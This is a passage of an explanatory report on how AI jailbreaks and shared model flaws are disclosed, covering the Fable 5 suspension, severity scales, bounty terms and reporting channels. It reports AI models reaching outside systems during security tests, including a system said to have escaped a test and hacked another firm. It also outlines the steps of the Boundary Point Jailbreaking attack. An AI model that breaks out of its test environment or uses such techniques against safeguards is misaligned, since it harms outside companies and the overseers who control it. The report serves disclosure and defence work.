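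Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. But Moussouris said the signatories she knew had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what other models can do than of what Amazon found.

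### One model withdrawn, others still available

If Anthropic's tests were right, several other models could do the same work as Fable 5, and an attacker could switch to GPT-5.5 the same afternoon Fable 5 was suspended. Defenders could switch too, but companies that had built products on Fable 5 had to do so without warning. Withdrawing a model makes most sense when it offers attackers something they can't get elsewhere, so the government needed to test the alternatives before the suspension.

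The answer also affects whom to tell. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 did not share Amazon's jailbreak in the usual sense, because nobody had to trick them. If officials thought that finding such flaws was too dangerous an ability for the public to have, they also needed to speak to OpenAI and Moonshot. If they thought the ability was acceptable, the report showed only that Fable 5's classifiers were inconsistent, and Amazon and Anthropic could have handled that themselves. Anthropic, Moussouris and CNAS do not mention a private warning to the other developers.

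The US government heard about this jailbreak early, unlike Spectre and Meltdown, and it restricted the product. A finder who tells a government about a flaw before a fix exists now has to consider that the government may restrict the product. A company could report a rival's flaw in the hope of getting its product suspended, and developers might respond by letting fewer outsiders test their models. Nothing suggests that Amazon had this motive. It sells Claude itself, and it later helped Anthropic review the findings.

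The directive also made the jailbreak public before there was a fix. Anthropic had to tell customers why the models were unavailable, and its statement outlined the technique. Moussouris had published the wording by 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. This did little harm because the model was offline. If the same wording had worked on a model that was still running, that model's users would have been exposed.

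Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. Attackers can therefore still get the ability described in Amazon's report. The change can only stop them from using this technique to reach any abilities Fable 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8.

False alarms mainly affect ordinary programmers. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that organisations without access to Mythos would have to do some of their defensive work with a weaker model. Anthropic accepts these false alarms because, it says, a wide safety margin makes it less likely that a seriously harmful request gets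 through. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

### CNAS's proposals

CNAS published its analysis on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It took no firm position on how serious the jailbreak was, and mainly complained that the government had no regular way to find out.

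It expected more such cases because attackers had recently gained a better method. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a defence that had withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. The following month, the UK AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needs only a closed model's replies. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful requests that the model refuses, and distorts their text at random until some versions get through. The attacker then adds a piece of text to the requests and adjusts it to increase the share that get through, while gradually removing the distortion. By the end, the added text works on the original requests, and often on others too.

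The 2023 suffixes had to be developed on open models and then transferred to closed ones, but this method can work directly on a closed model. A developer therefore can't assume that keeping its model's files private will stop others from rediscovering the flaw. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

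CNAS recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, test it on models across the industry, judge its severity, share information within the government and authorise public disclosure. The response would depend on the risk. The developer might repair its safeguards or require users to prove their identity, and cutting off public access would remain an option. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

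Testing many models would have addressed the central dispute over Fable 5 before the government acted. But CNAS describes information-sharing only within the US government. It also proposes monthly meetings with model developers, which could be used for warnings, but a new jailbreak may require a warning sooner. The process has no stated role for product vendors.

Government control over publication could also cause problems. CNAS doesn't say what happens if a finder wants to publish and the agencies refuse, or how long they may take. A foreign developer might be reluctant to trust two US agencies with an unfixed flaw, especially after the directive.

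### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It developed the scale with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

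An assessor scores four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which it works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

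The sum of the scores gives the initial level. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the finding CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the initial level but cannot lower it. Reasons to raise it include, for example, that the jailbreak has no near-term remedy or has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces an SQL injection example found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

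The same model behavior can also score differently depending on when it happens. Log4Shell was a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker an enormous advantage and could have been rated critical. A jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell today gives an attacker nothing new and scores zero, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

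By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would also rate CJS-0, because other models could do the same work. An official who suspected that the technique could uncover harder flaws would score its capability gain above zero, and its simplicity would then raise the total. Both sides could have used the scale to identify which test they needed to run, though the scale alone would not have settled their disagreement.

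### Whether the scale counts affected models

None of the four criteria measures how many models or products a jailbreak affects. Breadth might appear to, but it counts what an attacker can do with the jailbreak and not where it works. CNAS proposed its own criteria, which have a similar gap:

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
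| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | Not a criterion |
| Does it work in long agentic tasks? | Not a criterion | Depth |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How many models or products are affected? | Not a criterion | Not a criterion, but tested separately |

A jailbreak's score can even be lower because of what other models can do. This makes sense when those models do the same work without a jailbreak, as Anthropic found with Amazon's examples. But suppose one jailbreak works on the best models of five developers, and none of these models would help an attacker without it. An assessor at one company might conclude that the capability gain is zero because the jailbreak also works on the other four models. If all five assessors reasoned this way, they would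 all rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic could prevent this by stating that the comparison covers only what attackers can do without using the jailbreak on any model.

Even then, a jailbreak could receive the same score whether it affected one model or five. Anthropic's list of reasons for raising the level does not include the number of affected models, but the list is open-ended, so an assessor could still raise the level for a jailbreak that affected more of them.

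The bug bounty company 0DIN includes this number directly. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

in which BV and BM stand for the breadth of vendors and models affected, RT for flexibility across subjects and FD for the danger of the output. Take a jailbreak with 0.5 for each of the last two. If BV and BM are both 0.2, it scores 3.8 out of 10. If they are both 1, it scores 7.0. This would help a coordinator to decide how many developers to call. It would be less useful for deciding whether to suspend a model, because the formula doesn't ask what attackers can already do without the jailbreak.

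Resilient Cyber objects to a different omission in Anthropic's draft, which doesn't consider what the jailbroken model can do in each product. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. Ordinary software has had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). US federal agencies used CVSS scores for years to set patching deadlines, then moved to a method that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. For a jailbreak, a product vendor or deployer would have to judge how dangerous it is in their own product.

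Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity on the scale, because a technique gets the full score for discoverability once it is public and may get zero while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but a company could use it to argue against any publication. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to own the scale, since developers would otherwise be rating flaws in their own products. Resilient Cyber's author discloses having helped to found AIVSS, a competing OWASP project.

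### Anthropic's reporting programme

On 30 June, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using against power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

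In the 7 May 2026 rules for its general bug bounty, Anthropic says that researchers are free to report similar flaws in other organisations' services and that it will never try to stop them. This is unusually open; some other bounties have stricter secrecy terms. But the general bounty excludes jailbreaks, so this permission doesn't automatically extend to the new programme. Anthropic would need to repeat it there for a finder to rely on it.

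The general rules also forbid researchers from revealing a flaw's existence or details to a third party before Anthropic confirms in writing. A researcher can probably satisfy both rules by testing the technique on the other company's model and reporting only that result, without mentioning Claude. Read literally, "a third party" would also include a government agency.

An older Anthropic policy, which closed in May 2026, went further by asking anyone who found a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each company (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty that replaced it permits such reports but does not ask for them. The request matters because a finder whom one company has already paid has little reason to spend time contacting the others.

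Anthropic also promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. In that announcement, it made no similar promise to warn other developers or the companies that build products on Claude. If a jailbreak affects several models, the government could therefore hear about it from Anthropic before the other developers do.

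### Developments since July

By mid-July, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Axios had expected it to handle reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Moussouris describes its work as coordinating scans, checking findings and prioritizing repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That work addresses conventional flaws, and it is unclear whether Gold Eagle also does what CNAS wanted for jailbreaks.

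Anthropic has since introduced three levels of access for verified security professionals. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, the second covers authorised penetration testing, and the third covers testing of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's classifiers can be less strict with these users, which partly addresses Moussouris's complaint. Programmers who are not security professionals may still trigger false alarms.

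The effort to rate jailbreaks has moved to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry group. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three criteria in Anthropic's draft. Ratings are easier to compare when developers share one system, but the Forum's members would still be judging flaws in their own models.

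## Separate and joint announcements by AI labs in late 2026

In both cases below, AI developers had a common problem to announce, though neither case is a prompt injection or a jailbreak. The public heard about the two problems in very different ways. After their models broke into outside companies during security tests, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made separate announcements over about seven weeks. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly warned of weaknesses in cryptography but withheld almost all the technical detail.

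### Four developers and one testing firm

Irregular is a startup that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. In May 2026, models from all four companies reached outside systems during its tests. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test systems connected to the internet while the models' instructions described a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) gives Irregular's account of when it told the developers.

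| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The models reach outside systems |
| Late July | Irregular privately tells the developers |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces that its models hacked three outside companies |
| By 7 August | OpenAI and Meta have announced cases of their own |
| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini broke into three companies |
| By 19 September | Irregular confirms that all four developers' cases were one issue |

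The timing of Anthropic's announcement made the common cause harder to see. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that just over a week earlier, OpenAI had said that one of its systems escaped from a test and hacked another technology firm. That firm was Hugging Face. According to IBM, the test was internal and the models escaped through an unknown software flaw. If so, the break-in probably had nothing to do with Irregular's mistake. But a reader in early August had two reports of models hacking real companies, and could easily have concluded that models were defeating their developers' security everywhere.

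Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) connected cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through Irregular on 7 August, and The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) did the same two days later. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributed all three to a misconfigured test environment. It left out Google, which had known about its case since the end of July. Anyone who used the entry to count the affected developers would have undercounted them for another 39 days.

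Google thought the break-ins by its Gemini model did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal had the story.

Each developer could improve its own model, but only Irregular could correct the common cause, its test environment, and any other customers needed to ask whether their tests had the same fault. Meta's model was instructed to attack a fictitious company but attacked a real one whose website used the same name, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Any other business that shared a name with one of Irregular's invented targets had good reason to check its records for May.

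Secrecy protected almost no one in this case, because by 7 August Irregular said it had no open issues, and an attacker could not use the details of a faulty test that no longer ran. The firm may have owed each client confidentiality, but the clients could have agreed to a short joint statement giving the number of developers, the dates and the cause.

### Two cryptography stories in one week

The cryptography case was harder, because the weaknesses were in systems still in use. Computers on the internet use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and check each other's identity. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve in a reasonable time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the two most common kinds, RSA and elliptic curves, so NIST has issued post-quantum standards based on different problems, and organisations are gradually moving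 to them.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind these newer standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, found that the attack did not threaten any standard in practice. Anthropic had shared the work privately with several cryptographers beforehand, and *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes how the preparations fed rumours. On 26 November, *Nature* speculated about a devastating breakthrough. The panel's website then appeared, with a list of eminent members and a promise of a statement, and people took it as a sign of disaster. Knodel concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. An established panel that regularly issued statements might also have attracted less attention.

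Two days after Anthropic's publication, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The agency called the danger significant. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office wrote that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote both statements.

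The two statements are compatible. An attack might be so expensive that only a few governments could use it, which would worry the owner of military secrets much more than a bank customer. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) reads them roughly this way. But the agencies did not explain the difference. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) lists interpretations ranging from "All cryptography is broken" to "Everything is fine".

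The agencies also left unclear whether they meant the research Anthropic had just published. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's research, new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. He had learned of it from the US through classified channels and would not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and kept Britain's existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems.

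### The joint statement of 5 December

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

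The two companies did not name any algorithms, disclose their methods, or give the exact dates of their discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported the discoveries or work out how long they kept them secret. The companies also did not say whether they had both found the same weakness. If they had, it would be strong evidence that a third party could find it too.

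The two companies said they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems earlier. Other organisations can learn more from this schedule than from the phrase "no immediate threat", because the companies know what the weaknesses are and are paying for the change themselves.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail. One was on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other was on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither affected a system in production, so publishing them endangered nobody. The companies evidently apply a stricter rule when people still depend on the algorithm.

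Telling a government first also makes more sense here than for an ordinary bug, because no vendor owns the mathematics of RSA or elliptic curves, and NIST and the NSA set the standards that many organisations follow. But the NSA also breaks codes, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them for its own use, but acknowledges that only people with classified access could answer. A finder who reports to such an agency has to trust it to put defence first. This time the government and the companies planned their announcements together, whereas Anthropic said the June order on Fable 5 gave it no specific details of the problem.

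The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, had argued in *Fortune* the day before that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies cited her argument to defend testing their models on cryptography. Her argument is also a reason not to rely on secrecy for long, as the companies accept when they point out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

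### What outsiders guessed

People could infer some of the missing details from the NSA's advisory. Its list of algorithms to look for in existing systems included the popular 256-bit elliptic curves, but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied the list within hours of the advisory and concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

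Hurst (2026) was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The NSA already recommended P-384 and longer RSA keys, so it might have published the same list without any new attack. Hurst added that the question could not be settled from the public wording.

Other hints conflicted. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, posted a warning about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He later backed down and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times for the claim that RSA was safe. Soghoian complained that the experts who knew the answer were, as far as he understood, sworn to secrecy, leaving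 everyone else to work from "breadcrumbs".

Investors also had to guess which systems were affected. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*). Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Some of this may have been a reaction to rumours the week before that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem in mathematics. After the joint statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*). The companies had still not told bitcoin's owners what they most needed to know, whether elliptic curves were affected.

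### When a warning can leave out the details

A warning that leaves out the details of a flaw can work if people can protect themselves without them. Moving to post-quantum cryptography helps whether the weakness is in RSA or in elliptic curves. Hurst and Valsorda agreed on this remedy even though they disagreed about the algorithm. Ordinary users needed the details even less, and Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, simply told them to keep their software up to date. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

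An early warning also matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack on the encryption becomes practical. A medical record sent in 2026 that must stay private for ten years needs encryption that will hold until 2036. Nobody can protect the recorded copy afterwards, so an organisation may need to hurry even if the attack isn't practical yet. Most companies had no advance warning of Spectre because it was published early.

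The lack of detail causes more trouble for organisations that can't switch completely. The NSA suggested using RSA or P-384 temporarily where newer digital signatures weren't available. An engineer who believed Prince's first post would have thought RSA was unsafe and might have rejected that advice. Soghoian also worried that a hurried change without proper planning and testing could be expensive and take important systems offline. Naming the affected algorithms would help engineers decide which systems could wait.

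It would also help attackers, but perhaps not very much, because someone who knows that a particular curve is weak still has to work out the mathematics of the attack. But just knowing that an attack exists helps, since a rival lab can direct its models at the same problem with more confidence. The companies may have had this in mind when they strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on cryptography.

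### Whether this could work for prompt injection

Prompt injection has no equivalent of the post-quantum standards. A company cannot switch to a model that reliably ignores injected text, so the warning would have to recommend a restriction, such as turning off an agent's web access. Users might accept this for a week, but they are unlikely to give up a useful feature for months if nobody will tell them what the danger is.

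A hint about a chatbot flaw is also much easier to turn into an attack. If xAI had warned that Grok trusted instructions it had decrypted itself, a skilled reader could have tried the idea that afternoon. Even naming the product might prompt people to look for the flaw, because anyone with an account can try different wordings on a chatbot, while few people can search for a weakness in elliptic curves.

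A useful warning might still have to reveal something about the flaw. For example, OpenAI could have told Codex users to replace its ready-made list of permitted domains with their own. An attacker would then probably have searched the list for the unsafe domain, but the warning would have been worth giving because users could have stopped using the list immediately.

Withholding details should work better for attacks that take a lot of searching to find. A developer could announce that testers had found a universal jailbreak through a long automated search, but withhold the text that worked. Other developers could check their defences, although they would need to see the examples privately to know whether they had blocked the same attack. The text would stay secret only as long as it remained hard to find.

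## Reporting channels today, and the proposals for a common one

Rival developers and outside researchers can privately report a new attack to an AI company only if the company has a channel for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how many AI companies provide one.

The researchers merged product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research company, into a list of 264 vendors. They searched bug bounty sites, the web and the vendors' own sites for disclosure policies, and found a reporting channel for 168 vendors. The other 96, or 36%, had none, not even an email address for security reports. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but someone who finds a flaw would probably miss them too. Of all 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only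 a contact address.

Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 48% mentioned them and only 8% had no reporting channel. By contrast, 68% of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms had no reporting channel.

The study also gives acceptance rates for each type of flaw, but these have a much smaller base. The researchers counted how often a policy expressly put a type of flaw in or out of scope:

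| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its replies) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% figure for prompt injection is therefore out of 14 mentions. If each mention came from a different vendor, about 4% of the 264 vendors explicitly accepted reports of prompt injection, and about 1% did so for jailbreaks.

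A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but Cursor has fixed prompt injection flaws. Another 49 such vendors used bounty sites whose forms include AI categories. The figures also date quickly, since the researchers' data end in August 2025 and they counted 205 AI-related policy changes since 2018, mostly in the last few years.

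A finder who reports a shared flaw through a product vendor's own channel may reach the wrong company. Piao and colleagues point out that the vendor may receive a report about a model it doesn't control, and that the finder may not know which model the product uses. They recommend that the vendor forward such reports to the model developer or name the AI services it depends on, so that finders can report to them directly. Naming these services would also help a finder who discovers a flaw in the model and wants to know which products to warn about.

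### Twelve reporting systems and little sharing

A company that receives a report often has no duty to pass it on. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators and bug bounty companies. Four of the 12 systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each accepts reports only about its owner's products. The other eight, run by coordinators and public databases, accept reports about any company's AI.

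Eight of the 12 have some process for sharing reports with other organisations, including three of the four that developers run. But the researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A sharing process may cover only a government agency or a supplier, so competitors may not hear about a flaw even where a process exists.

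Someone who finds a flaw that affects many products has to contact each company, and the forms differ greatly. OpenAI's bounty form has 7 fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or plans to. Without that answer, a company might keep a flaw under embargo for weeks when it is already on social media. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know the model's version and how the finder reached it, for example through a website, a direct connection or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

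### How FLARE-AI sends one report to several organisations

FLARE-AI is the researchers' own answer to these problems. They released it on 1 July 2026 as an open-source website where anyone can write one report and address it to several organisations. In outline, it works like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime.
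2. The reporter names the affected systems and describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, and the earlier answers determine which of the others appear, up to about 30.
3. The site turns the answers into a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The file can include steps for reproducing the flaw and the reporter's plans for publication.
4. The site suggests recipients based on the systems named and the type of flaw. The reporter can change the selection.
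5. The reporter downloads the file, and the site can send copies to recipients that have agreed to take them.

The last step is still limited. At launch, Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo and said that only "a few organizations", which they didn't name, had agreed to receive reports from it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't mean they accept reports, and a finder can't assume that a company on the suggested list will receive anything.

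According to Carnegie Mellon University, FLARE-AI can pass reports to CERT/CC through VINCE, CERT/CC's private reporting website. Specialists there review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, said they could examine a flaw across platforms and issue CVE identifiers and public notices. CERT/CC issued no identifier for the two jailbreaks in its April 2025 notice, so issuing them for AI flaws may not become routine for some time.

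FLARE-AI relies on the reporter to name the affected systems and uses those names to suggest which developers should receive the report, so someone who has tested only one model may send it to only one developer. Some academics the researchers consulted were unsure whether to select every affected model separately. The site also can't identify which products were built on a model, and Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that pass down the supply chain for future work.

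The site also does not arrange embargoes. A reporter can state a planned publication date, but nobody at FLARE-AI asks the recipients to agree to it. If a reporter writes to five developers and CERT/CC on the same day, all six have equal notice, which is better than in April 2025, when vendors' notice ranged from 17 to 50 days. But one developer might announce a fix the next week, before CERT/CC has settled a date with the rest. For a serious flaw in several models, a reporter who can wait a few days would probably do better to send the report to CERT/CC first and ask it to contact the developers.

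### When a bounty stops a finder from telling the second developer

A finder who knows whom to warn may have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave studied the terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must be accepted and sign an NDA. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

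A researcher who submits a jailbreak to OpenAI's bounty may then discover that it also works on Gemini. Google needs to know, but the technique is one of the "findings" that the researcher has promised to keep secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, and a court might well allow a private warning, but few independent researchers would want to risk a lawsuit. OpenAI could give permission or warn Google itself, but the researcher can't make it do either.

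Confidentiality is legitimate here because publishing a working method for getting weapons advice before it is fixed would be dangerous. That danger justifies an embargo of weeks or months, but not requiring a researcher to remain silent after the developer has fixed the problem, or forbidding them to tell a rival's security team.

Anthropic's rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 are much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected vendors. They suspect that government pressure over Fable 5 explains the difference, because a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon is hardly less serious than a cyber jailbreak.

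Under one proposal, NDAs would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or a set period has passed. The NDAs would also include express exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Any developer could make these changes alone, without waiting for a new institution.

People who find flaws outside a bounty program may have no useful way to report them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that xAI's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but Adversa also struggled to get answers from xAI about the Grok leak.

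### What developers tell each other

The first developer to receive a report could warn the others. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to do this voluntarily. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers attempts to break into or manipulate models, model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and flaws such as jailbreaks.

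The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have shared security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories", and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. This seems to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' finding that developers rarely share reports with competitors, but those researchers were looking at confidential arrangements from the outside. The Forum's statement shows that some sharing has happened, but not how often, how quickly, or whether a finder's report normally leads to a warning. The usage figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for would help answer these questions.

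The Forum's membership also limits who would be warned. In June 2026, its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). These companies own five of the eight services in CERT/CC's 2025 notice. DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI own the other three and would not have received a warning under the agreement. The agreement also does not provide for telling the many companies that build products on the members' models.

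### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think an independent organisation should eventually take over passing on reports. It would have four functions, the first being to take in reports all year from users and outside researchers. It would check each person's identity and ask them to accept narrower confidentiality terms than the bounties use. Identity checks make it harder for criminals to join to collect jailbreaks, but they may also put off honest finders. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use, so a researcher may not want to give their name to an organisation that the developers help to fund.

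Its second function would be to grade the severity of jailbreaks. Developers now grade jailbreaks in their own models, often by unpublished standards, and have an incentive to grade them low. The clearing house would use one public standard, written with the developers' help, and ask outside specialists to judge whether an answer was dangerous. A biologist might find that alarming instructions would never work, or that a harmless-looking answer supplied the one step an attacker lacked.

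Next, the clearing house would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the developers to make repairs. It could also help them share repairs, for example by holding a common set of attacks for training filters. To know whom to notify, it would first have to test each jailbreak on all the main models. After Fable 5, developers may also object to governments learning of a flaw when they do. They would have more reason to accept this if governments had agreed in advance on what evidence they would need before restricting a model.

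Finally, after the embargo, the clearing house would pay finders from a fund supplied by the developers, credit them publicly, and publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. These statistics would let outsiders compare developers for the first time. But if developers could decide when a jailbreak was fixed, those with the loosest definition of a fix might report the shortest times. The clearing house would therefore need to retest each model and publish how often the jailbreak still worked.

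Barton-Cooper and Gleave write mainly about developers and say little about the product vendors that depend on them. Stanford CRFM's earlier *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a disclosure centre that would route reports to everyone who could help, including suppliers of training data. It acknowledged that companies often use general-purpose models without saying so, which makes it difficult to list everyone who should be told. A clearing house could publish a general notice for companies it can't reach privately.

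### The objections

Google's position would be a problem for any such organisation, because the company doesn't think a disclosure programme is the right way to handle jailbreaks. According to Piao and colleagues, Google's reasons are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it "may be completely infeasible". Google does still accept several other kinds of prompt attack in its bounty.

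The first reason is sound when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but much weaker when the answer helps the user harm somebody else. The second reason is probably true, but Google can't adjust its filters for an attack it hasn't seen. Google instead relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that they could flag an answer but had nowhere to explain the method that produced it.

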